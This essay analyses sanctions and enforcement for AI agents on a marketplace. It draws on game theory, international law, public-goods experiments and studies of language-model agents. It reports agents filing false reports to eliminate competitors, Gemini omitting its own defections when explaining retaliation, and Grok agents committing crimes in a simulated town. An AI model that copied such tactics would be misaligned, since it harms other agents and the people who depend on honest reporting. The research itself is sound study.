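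According to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a member may pay a fine without being forced to because staying in the group can be worth more than leaving, even after the fine. Suppose A earns 3 per round on this marketplace and could earn 2.5 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 30 and leaving is worth 25, so A will pay up to 5 to stay. The group has to agree on the amounts and due dates, but it needs no central enforcer. If A could leave and come back under a new name, it would pay nothing.

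Neither of the essay's two measures of repair works well for irreversible losses. Money can make up for a SpaceX rocket landing on your car, but not for one landing on an irreplaceable work of art. The essay says that SpaceX should still pay and do what it can in that case. The same problem arises when an agent deletes the only copy of another's research data. Compensation doesn't clearly limit what the offender owes for such losses, so a marketplace should probably set a maximum in advance and put more effort into backups.

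Rarely detected offences are a greater difficulty, because an offender that pays compensation only when caught can still profit. The commenter who raised this objection argues that a caught thief has to answer for all the harm that the average caught thief is responsible for. The commenter adds that few thieves can afford to repay that much, so society has to punish them by other means.

A compensation fund could meet part of this objection. Suppose the marketplace charges A 60 for the lockout, gives 15 to B, and puts 45 into a fund for victims whose attackers it never identified. If it identifies the attacker in one lockout out of four, the fund can give the other three victims 15 each. The charge is large enough to deter A, and all of it goes towards repair. A habitual offender pays for its own unsolved lockouts, although a seller that has offended only once also pays for other sellers'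 lockouts. The scheme does nothing about offenders that can't pay.

### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can also apply the principle of taking away the offender's profit and no more when the other side has broken no rule but made an unfair offer. Suppose A proposes how to divide 10 with B. If B accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if B refuses, neither gets anything. B thinks an even split is fair, but A offers only 4.

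A has no reason to offer more if B always accepts, but always refusing would lose B 4 each time, perhaps over an honest disagreement. Under Yudkowsky's rule, discussed under Justice Theory, B should accept slightly less than five times in six. A keeps 6 when B accepts, so on average it gets slightly less than the 5 it could have had by offering an even split.

| A offers B | A would keep | B accepts slightly less than | B expects about |
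|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Always accepts | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 times in 6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 times in 7 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 times in 9 | 0.56 |

This is the deterrence condition in another form. By offering 4, A tries to gain 1 more than its fair share. A loses 6 if B refuses, so B needs to refuse slightly more than one time in six to deter this. B can't change how much A loses from a refusal, but it can adjust how often it refuses, and it doesn't need to investigate because it can see the offer.

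The response grows with the unfairness of the offer, but it takes away at most slightly more than A stood to gain from that offer. It therefore can't escalate from one exchange to the next, as it would if each side returned more harm than it received.

Some years earlier, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a version without chance. In its example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, getting 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. You consider 12 each fair, but the other agent considers 11 for you and 13 for it fair. Accepting its terms would reward it for having a convenient idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an outcome such as 10 for you and 11 for it. Both of you do better than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it could have had on your terms,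 so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

A commenter proposed a less wasteful rule: each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. You would get 11 and the other agent 12, both more than in Yudkowsky's outcome. But the other agent gets 12 whatever it says about your share, so it could announce that you deserve 9, out of spite or by mistake, and lose nothing. Another commenter concluded that some penalty for unfairness is necessary, even if tiny, and that it should be larger when agents trust each other less or communicate less reliably. Several commenters noted that a larger penalty also wastes more when both sides are honest and disagree.

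Yudkowsky points out that the method has a practical limit, because refusing hurts the other side only if it can't get the same deal elsewhere. If A can take its offer of 4 to another buyer who accepts, A loses nothing when B refuses.

### Penalties that rise with repeat offences

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared fisheries, irrigation systems and similar resources without ruining them. One of the eight principles she drew from them is graduated sanctions, under which the penalty depends on how serious the offence is and on its context. First-time offenders usually get a light penalty, and repeat offenders get heavier ones.

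Light first penalties make more sense alongside monitoring. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists this as another principle, with monitors who actively audit both the state of the resource and what its users do. A small penalty may be enough where people expect someone to notice a violation.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, works out a simple model for institutions that include AI agents. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail, so lower numbers are better:

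- If both cooperate, each serves 1 year.
- If both defect, each serves 2 years.
- If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves 3 years.

Defecting therefore always saves a player 1 year. The institution keeps a count *k* of each player's past defections and adds λ*k* years to the sentence for each new defection, where λ sets how steeply the penalties rise. Once λ*k* is more than 1, cooperating gives a player a shorter sentence whatever the other player does.

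With λ at 0.5, the first defection carries no extra penalty, the second adds half a year, the third adds 1 year and the fourth adds 1.5. Harré's argument that agents that look ahead will avoid building up a record, even if the first penalties are light, seems too optimistic. The record matters only to an agent that expects to defect again, so a calculating agent could use up its two profitable defections, save 1.5 years and then stop defecting. If it could get a new identity, it could start over. A safer schedule takes back the whole gain from the first offence and raises only the additional penalty.

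Graduated sanctions also put less weight on a single uncertain finding, which matters a great deal for agents. In the marketplace above, a seller that offends in a given period is five times as likely to be sanctioned as one that doesn't (25% against 5%). If the errors are independent, a seller that offends in every period is 25 times as likely as an honest one to be sanctioned in two particular periods, and 125 times as likely in three. The heavy penalties then fall mostly on sellers that actually offend.

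This reasoning fails if the same fault causes every error. An honest agent with unusual but permitted habits might repeatedly set off the same detector, so someone should review the case before the penalties become severe. Records also need to expire. An honest seller would receive about five mistaken sanctions over 100 periods, and a marketplace that kept every record would eventually treat it as a habitual offender. Harré suggests letting the count decay over time, so that occasional lapses don't count against an agent forever. But if the count decays too quickly, an agent can time its violations to keep its penalties light.

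Simulations by Zosh and colleagues suggest that graduated sanctions don't always emerge. In their model of a shared resource, a planner that set fines chose graduated ones only when the agents judged new situations by their similarity to earlier ones. When the planner could redistribute the money from fines, it chose very harsh penalties. This may be because a fine that goes back to the group costs the group nothing. If so, the compensation fund described earlier could also encourage harsh penalties. Agents that elected representatives to set the policy managed the resource fairly well without graduated sanctions. So graduated sanctions are one workable arrangement, and Ostrom's communities may have needed them for reasons that don't apply to every group of agents.

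Under a published schedule of rising penalties, the penalty increases only if the offender breaks the rule again. The offender can stop the increase at any time by complying, and it knows the maximum in advance. The schedule may still look like escalation to the offender, since each penalty is harsher than the last. In a feud, however, each side's response gives the other a reason to respond, and each side decides for itself how much harm to return. A schedule loses its advantages over a feud if the marketplace counts protests or appeals as new offences. The same kind of schedule can apply to agents that repeatedly make false accusations.

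### What states may do to each other

Like many agents, countries often have no court they can force an opponent to attend and no police to call. International law therefore lets an injured country respond on its own, within limits. The UN's International Law Commission set out those limits in *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the rules on state responsibility it adopted in 2001.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation, but that a country may take in response to a wrong by another country. For example, it might freeze the other's assets or suspend a trade agreement. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid, need no such justification. B could therefore stop buying from A without justification, but would need one to withhold goods that A had already paid for.

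Before taking a countermeasure, the injured country must call on the other to stop the wrong and repair the damage. It must also announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. This gives the other side a chance to explain an accident. The injured country may skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to preserve its rights, for instance by freezing assets before the other side can withdraw them. Agents can move money in milliseconds, so they could claim urgency almost every time. An agent version of the rule should perhaps let the injured party freeze something without notice, but never take or destroy it.

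The injured country also acts at its own risk. If the other country did nothing wrong, the countermeasure is itself a wrong, even if it was taken in good faith. Under such a rule, A would owe B compensation if it punished B for a lockout that a technical fault had caused, so A would have a reason to check the logs first.

Third parties have some protection too. In *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that a countermeasure may affect the interests of third parties but may not take away their rights. Corn Products had rights of its own under the North American trade agreement, so the defence failed. If B's countermeasure keeps A's shop closed for a day, a customer who has paid and is waiting for a delivery can complain, but someone who might have bought something there can't.

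The size of the response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights were at stake. Courts have not tried to reduce this to a formula. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* describes a dispute that began when France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London. The United States responded with an order suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this response because an important principle of American air policy was at stake, although it cost the French side rather more than the refusal had cost the American side. The tribunal admitted that its judgement could only be very approximate.

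Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube, in breach of a treaty with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river the two countries had in common. An agent that took over a shared database because a partner had failed to meet its obligations would be making a similar mistake.

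Under international law, countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights, or interfere with diplomats or procedures for settling disputes, whatever the other side has done. The last two restrictions let the parties keep talking to each other. For agents, the equivalent would be never to block an opponent's messages or its access to the complaints system, since a truce usually depends on both.

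A country must also, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse. B could suspend A's access to a shared service and restore it later, but it could not restore files it had deleted. According to the commission's commentary, irreparable damage could amount to punishment. The only legitimate purpose of countermeasures is to get the other country to stop the wrong and repair the damage.

That purpose also determines when the measures end. The injured country must lift them as soon as the other country has complied, which may require reparation as well as stopping the wrong. It must suspend them earlier if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the other country is obstructing the court in bad faith.

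An agent that follows these rules can defend its rights without waiting for an authority, and its opponent always knows how to end the dispute. But the rules do little to deter violations that usually go undetected. If A has to compensate B only for the 15 that B lost, and only in the one case out of four that B can prove, secret lockouts remain profitable. Deterring them requires a further penalty that still applies after A has complied, and an injured agent is in a poor position to decide how large that penalty should be.

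## Who should judge violations and impose sanctions?

An injured agent can misjudge both who harmed it and how much punishment is enough. The philosopher John Locke gave a classic argument for leaving both decisions to someone else.

### Judging your own case

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argues that where there is no government, anyone may punish a person who breaks the moral law, though only the victim may claim compensation. He concedes that people favour themselves and their friends, and that anger and revenge lead them to go too far in punishing others. He treats this as a reason to have a government, which can supply a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out the judge's sentences.

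A software agent can favour itself without any anger, as Gemini did when it left its own defections out of its explanation for retaliating.

Locke thought people were better off with no government than under an absolute monarch, because the monarch judges his own case too. A marketplace that sells its own lamps is in a similar position when it rules on a rival lamp seller's complaint against it.

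In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks what should happen if most people pay a private agency to protect them while a few independents go on enforcing their own rights. He argues that the agency may stop independents from punishing its clients by unreliable procedures. He reasons that if it is wrong to harm someone unless they are guilty, it is also wrong to harm them without knowing that they are guilty. An independent who punishes on a hunch therefore acts wrongly even if the hunch is correct.

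Suppose B blames every lockout on whichever seller logged in most recently, and is right six times in ten. On Nozick's argument, the marketplace may forbid B to punish anyone by this method, even before B has punished an innocent seller. But Nozick also holds that those who ban a risky activity must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. He thinks the cheapest way to do this is probably to protect the independents in their disputes with the agency's clients. A marketplace that bans retaliation and then takes a month to answer complaints has not provided that compensation.

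The weak point is who decides which procedures are reliable. Nozick's agency uses its own standards, and he admits that it has no special right to do so. Anyone may resist a procedure they consider unreliable, but only the agency is strong enough to enforce its view. A marketplace would have a better claim to judge if it published its procedure and error rates, because owners could then check whether it does better than their own agents.

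### How a public verdict can organise a boycott

Locke thought that a judge needs the power to enforce the sentence. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *What is Law?* (2010) that a clear verdict can be enough without that power, provided it lets people coordinate their punishment.

In one model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cut costs in a way that may harm a buyer. Each buyer judges the seller's conduct by private standards that nobody else can work out. The buyers don't care about each other. Nobody can fine the seller, so the only sanction the buyers have is to stop buying.

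Suppose the seller earns 10 per round from each buyer, can gain 15 by cheating one of them, and values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. If only the cheated buyer stays away for the next round, the seller loses 9 and still profits from cheating. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 18, which is more than it gained. A two-round boycott by one buyer would cost the seller 17.1, slightly less than the joint boycott, because the second round's loss is discounted further.

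In the model, the second buyer has a reason to join the punishment even though it was not cheated. If it keeps buying, the seller and the other buyer see this and conclude that joint punishment is over, and the seller is then free to cheat the second buyer too. Suppose the second buyer loses 2 now by joining, and protection from cheating is worth 1 in every later round. With the same 90% discounting, the protection is worth 9, so the buyer joins.

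This works only if both buyers agree on what counts as cheating. An institution with no power of enforcement can provide that agreement by announcing which conduct is wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that its rulings need:

- They must be unambiguous, or neither buyer can count on the other to act.
- They must be general and stable, because a boycott today is worth joining only if the same rules will protect the buyer tomorrow.
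- The process must be open to new arguments, so that a buyer with unusual needs can get them recognised.

Medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California seem to have kept legal order without a central enforcer. AI agents may find this easier than people did, since an agent can look up a seller's record before every purchase.

The model shows that such an order can last, but not how one starts. The order is also fragile, because the whole scheme ends if a single buyer doesn't take part. Among thousands of buyers, some will always miss a notice or ignore it, so a real marketplace would need a boycott that still works when most, but not all, agents join.

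### What people do when they can punish each other

Laboratory experiments show what happens when peers punish one another without a trusted verdict. In the standard game, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 instead of 20, yet each would do better by keeping their own tokens. In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions rose sharply.

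In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage where players could punish whoever had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment at all.

An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), has more detail. It reports these average contributions, out of 20, for groups that stayed together for ten rounds.

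| Rules | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punishment only | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The first two rows come from the same six groups. The last row comes from three other groups, which also contributed more when nobody could punish (6.4), so the table somewhat exaggerates the damage that counter-punishment does.

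In the six groups, 30% of punishments drew retaliation. Of the players who retaliated, 44% returned as many points as they had received and 41% returned more. Punishment also lost much of its effect on free riders. Only 30% of its targets contributed more afterwards, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In one group, three players contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three hardly used punishment, and they cut their contributions substantially from round 7.

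The computer gave players new identification numbers each round, so nobody could build a reputation. Andrighetto et al. gave players fixed identifiers and did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. The players' ability to communicate mattered most in their experiment. This suggests that counter-punishment does the most harm when the parties are anonymous and do not communicate, as is often true of agents.

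Some players also punish people who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A player could pay one token to remove three from another player, who never learned who had punished them. They call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

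| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups and found that antisocial punishment was associated with a fall in contributions about four times as large as the rise associated with the same amount of punishment of free riders. A small amount of misdirected punishment can therefore cancel the benefit of a much larger amount of deserved punishment.

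Revenge explains part of this. Players who had been punished in the previous round punished cooperators more, but the link was clear in only seven cities. Some players may have wanted to finish ahead of the others, or resented generous players for making them look bad.

Antisocial punishment, meaning the punishment of people who cooperate, was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions work better alongside good formal institutions but don't replace them. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't establish cause, but it is some evidence against expecting agents to police one another well on a marketplace whose operator nobody trusts.

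### Would learning agents bother to punish?

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means they try different actions and repeat those that bring more reward. Such an agent will keep punishing only if punishing brings it more reward. Whether it does depends on whether the punisher is the victim (direct punishment) or a bystander (third-party punishment).

Suppose that punishing an offender lowers the punisher's reward by 1 and makes the offender behave properly in its next encounter, which saves the agent it meets there a loss of 3. A victim with a one in two chance of being that agent gains 1.5 on average, which exceeds the 1 it gives up, so it can learn to punish. A bystander with a one in ten chance gains only 0.3 on average, a net loss of 0.7, so it learns to leave offenders alone, even though each punishment would make the agents as a group 2 better off. Even the victim may learn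 slowly, because its reward drops immediately while the benefit comes later, mixed up with everything else that affects its reward.

Direct punishment is therefore easier to learn, but it leaves agents judging their own cases and doesn't help victims too weak to retaliate. Third-party punishment avoids both problems if bystanders are compensated for what they lose by punishing, for example by giving a better reputation to agents that refuse to help offenders. Agents that can choose their partners can also leave an offender, and they lose less by leaving than by punishing. The offender may then move on to partners that don't know its history.

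Even without separately learning to take revenge, a learning agent might also discover that punishing a competitor raises its own reward, whether or not the competitor did anything wrong.

Dividing agents into groups that police each other may help with favouritism. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a population of two groups in which cooperators punish only defectors from the other group. In a team of five whose common pot triples in value, a player who withholds a contribution of 1 saves 0.4, because 0.6 of it would have come back. If the two groups are the same size, the defector has an average of two teammates from the other group, so each must impose a fine of more than 0.2 to make defecting unprofitable.

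When two groups fine each other's members and only one group's fines are high enough to deter defection, members of that stricter group can defect without losing by it, because the lenient group sets the fines they face. Feng and colleagues find that cooperation is stable when the two groups punish equally and that an imbalance undermines it. On a marketplace where buyers can penalise sellers but sellers cannot penalise buyers, the buyers would therefore be expected to defect.

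### When agents can report their competitors

A marketplace can also ask agents only for information and do the punishing itself. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested this with language models in three simulated environments, for 15 rounds each:

- **Marketing.** Agents write social media posts to promote products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims.
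- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's, forbid harmful content and privacy violations.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake whose fish population regrows unless they catch too many. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries.

Every agent's instructions included the rules. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. In one version, the bad agents were models with extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more generally. In three other versions, the bad agents had hostile instructions, ranging from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon.

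Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target immediately and permanently. The specially trained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had taught the bad agents this tactic, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

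The mechanism fails because it accepts an accusation as proof and lets agents make accusations without giving anything up. If ten marketing agents share 100 votes equally, each gets 10, and removing any one of them raises the others to about 11. A dishonest agent can file a report every round, without waiting to notice a violation as an honest agent does. An honest agent that has been removed also can't defend itself by reporting its accuser.

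In the fishing scenario, by contrast, overfishing takes fish from everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real culprit. The trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. But bad agents instructed to win at all costs reported others indiscriminately, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds. Peer reports seem safest where the reporter suffers from the offence and gains nothing by removing an innocent agent. Competitors on a marketplace usually do gain from removing one another.

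Having more competitors did not make agents file false reports at a higher rate. More of the bad training did.

### Checking reports and scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements:

- **Checked** has a very small language model compare the accused agent's recent actions with the rules. It removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
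- **RepVote** gives each agent a reliability score. It adds up the scores of the agents that have reported the same target and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report lowers the score by more.

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3, so a newcomer's report is enough to trigger a check. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score under RepVote is

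(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

EscRepVote replaces *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first rejected report adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

| Rejected reports | RepVote score | EscRepVote score | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 (RepVote) | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3 (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
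| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can protect its score by filing two true reports for every false one, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false. EscRepVote would allow it only nine. Two agents with low scores of 1/3 can still trigger a check if they accuse the same target. The analysis behind the limits on false reports doesn't cover agents that coordinate.

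To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators removed and the share of rule-abiding agents removed by mistake. They combined these rates into a score, where 1 means no better than random removal and higher is better. The three middle columns below are for the specially trained bad agents. The last two cover all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in any setting | Settings where it did best |
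|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

The best mechanism wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simplest one while catching the same share of bad agents. But no mechanism was best in every case. Backfire did best in all three environments when the bad agents were explicitly told to abuse the reports, since each false report exposed its author to removal. But it also removed honest agents that made one mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejected. With the trained bad agents in the chatbot environment, it did worse than chance.

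EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It only stops acting on that agent's reports and relies on other agents to report the offender. This catches some bad agents more slowly but removes fewer good ones. When the bad agents in the marketing environment were told only to win, Backfire and EscRepVote eventually caught the same share of violators, but Backfire removed about twice the share of good agents. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. An operator that can't predict who will join its platform has good reason to choose EscRepVote.

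The checker was tiny because checking every report with a large model would be expensive. A better checker would probably help Backfire most, because it would reject fewer honest reports. However, a sophisticated agent might learn to write posts that mislead the checker, and the experiments did not include agents that tried this.

### Victims, peers, operators and tribunals

No single enforcer does well in every respect. One risk in the table is capture, where an enforcer comes to serve the parties it is supposed to oversee.

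| Enforcer | Bias | Cost | Speed | Exposure of the reporter | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | High | Low, unless a feud starts | Immediate | Complete | Low, but strong victims get more redress than weak ones |
| Peers | High among competitors | Low per report, plus checking | Fast if someone notices | High unless reports are confidential | Groups can collude |
| Central operator | Low, except where its own interests are at stake | Monitoring and staff | Fast | Low if it protects names | High if a few large sellers provide its income |
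| Independent tribunal | Lowest | Highest per case | Slow | Moderate, since the accused must be able to answer the evidence | Depends on who appoints and pays it |

Peers also have no reason to report an offence that benefits all of them, such as an agreement among all lamp sellers to keep prices high. Competition authorities deal with this by offering leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel. The paper suggests the same approach for AI agents, with the largest reward for the earliest report. A marketplace that did this would also need a good checker, because agents could invent a cartel to collect the reward.

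A central operator can see account logs that sellers can't, and it can act within seconds. It usually has little reason to favour either side in a dispute between two outside sellers. It has more reason to be biased if one of them brings in a tenth of its revenue, or if the complaint is about the operator itself, which may be dishonest. Idowu and colleagues describe some partial remedies from human institutions. Independent monitors sit in on the evaluation of construction bids only to watch for side deals, and some agencies rotate their staff because regulators who work with the same companies for years can come to think as those companies do. A marketplace could similarly rotate its checking between models from different developers, which would also make it harder for sellers to learn what any one checker misses.

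Reporters need protection because the agent they report may retaliate against them, but the accused also needs to know the case against it. In a lockout these needs rarely conflict, because the marketplace can show A the log entry of its login to B's account without revealing who reported it. They conflict more when the only evidence is another agent's testimony, and a marketplace should be slow to impose a severe sanction on testimony alone.

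An independent tribunal is the least biased option but too expensive for routine cases. Suppose a marketplace gets 1,000 reports a month, an automatic check costs 0.01, and a tribunal hearing costs 50. Sending every report to the tribunal would cost 50,000 a month, while checking them all automatically and sending only the 20 most serious or disputed cases to the tribunal would cost 1,010.

So it seems best to divide the work. Victims may protect themselves, for example by blocking an attacker, but they leave punishment to others. Peers report what they see. The operator checks the reports and imposes brief, reversible measures, such as freezing an account for an hour. The tribunal hears appeals, approves any severe or permanent sanction, and decides every complaint against the operator. A small community of agents may not be able to run a tribunal, but it could agree in advance on an outside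 party to settle its worst disputes.

### Appeals and corrections

Even a good system will sanction innocent agents. The marketplace described earlier caught one offender and mistakenly sanctioned about five honest sellers. Suppose every sanctioned seller appeals, and appeals clear 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty. About one innocent seller would then remain under sanction instead of five, while the expected number of guilty sellers under sanction would fall only from 1 to 0.9.

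That improvement depends on the appeal making different mistakes from the original check. If the same model hears the appeal with the same evidence, it will probably repeat its mistake. An appeal should go to a person or a different model, and the accused agent should be able to add evidence, such as its owner's instructions or a record of a network fault. Ye and Steinhardt suggest a cheap first check followed by a more expensive arbiter, though they did not test this arrangement.

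They also suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility instead of removal, which would make mistakes easier to undo but deter violations less. The marketplace could hold a fine in a separate account and keep a copy of any data it plans to delete until the appeal deadline passes. To discourage hopeless appeals, it could charge a small deposit and refund it to any agent with a reasonable case, even one that lost.

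Lifting a wrongful sanction doesn't fully undo it. If the marketplace wrongly closes B's shop for three days, and B normally makes 20 a day, B has lost 60 by the time it reopens. The marketplace should pay B the 60 if its own check was at fault, because this gives it a reason to improve the check. It should also delete the offence from B's record, or B's next penalty will be too high.

Reporters also need a way to correct the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one in ten accurate reports. Under EscRepVote, an agent that files only accurate reports will fall below the starting score after its third wrongly rejected report, or after about 30 reports in total. Its score then keeps falling towards zero, because the penalties grow faster than its confirmed reports can offset. This would hardly matter in a 15-round experiment, but on a permanent marketplace it would eventually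 silence the most diligent reporters. Letting reporters appeal rejections would help, as would letting old rejections expire.

A correction also has to reach everyone who acted on the original verdict. If other agents refuse to trade with B because the marketplace announced that B had tampered with an account, they will keep refusing until they learn that the verdict was overturned. The marketplace should therefore announce the reversal as prominently as it announced the verdict, and agents should check a seller's current record instead of relying on memory.

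## Do sanctions change how AI agents behave, or does prevention work better?

Accurate verdicts and fair appeals discourage violations only if sanctions affect what agents do next. Punishment works on people partly because they remember it and want to avoid more of it, but an AI agent may do neither. Prevention, which makes a forbidden action impossible, works regardless of what the agent remembers or wants, but someone has to know in advance which actions to block.

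### What can an agent lose?

If seller A disables seller B's account, the marketplace could make A or its owner lose any of several things.

| What the sanction takes | Why it might change behaviour | What can blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The agent learns to avoid whatever led to the loss | Training has ended |
| Funds | The agent weighs the fine against its gain | Its instructions give it no reason to care about the fine |
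| Access | The agent can't offend during a suspension | Its owner runs copies or opens a new account |
| Reputation | Other agents refuse to deal with it | It returns under a new name |
| The owner's money or time | The owner corrects or replaces the agent | Nobody can identify or reach the owner |

Fines act most directly on agents that are still learning. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, subtracted fines from the reward that agents were learning to maximise. In one game, five agents shared a pot like the one in Feng and colleagues' model, where a player gains 0.4 by withholding a contribution of 1. If each of the other four fines a withholder more than 0.1, contributing brings more reward, so agents should learn to contribute. In practice, the agents cooperated fully once each fine reached 0.3, but at 0.2 they did so only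 if punishing took little from the punisher's own reward.

These agents also punished a partner less often if earlier fines had failed to reduce its defections, so they avoided giving up reward to punish a partner that was unlikely to change. Rewarding agents for punishing can backfire. Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that adds artificial reward for punishment, and in a coin-collecting game, two agents trained with the added reward learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

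Most deployed language models don't learn from each encounter like this. They act on their instructions and on whatever record of past events they can access. If A's instructions are to win customers by any means and its record doesn't include the fine, it will probably behave the same way tomorrow. Restarting A with a blank memory has the same effect. And if A's owner runs twenty copies and the marketplace suspends one, the other nineteen carry on, perhaps without any information about the suspension.

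The owner usually has the memory and motive that the agent lacks. An owner who pays a fine can rewrite the agent's instructions or stop using it, but only after noticing the problem. A suspension works sooner because it stops the agent for a while even if the agent learns nothing, so it is partly a form of prevention.

### Crime in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* compares sanctions with prevention directly, in four studies from November 2026. Three researchers at CoordX built a simulated town for ten agents, based on an earlier simulation called Emergence World. All ten agents ran on the same Grok model from xAI. The researchers chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in Emergence World. Each agent had its own character profile, and one agent, Anchor, had a profile that included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

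Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and could use any of 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

In the first study, some towns had no enforcement, and in others the software refused every attempted crime. It blocked 87 attempts across three runs, leaving no crimes, although one of these towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Some towns kept a permanent, signed record of every action but didn't use it for anything, which made little difference. They averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in towns without the record, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. Other towns allowed a limited number of each type of crime. No run exceeded the limits, but in one run the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching.

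The second study added sanctions. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In some towns, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In others, the software could prove any report of a real crime by checking the signed record. Punching or intimidating someone now raised the offender's "influence", which increased its pay. The table gives totals over five three-day runs of each kind.

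| Rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against agents that had reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

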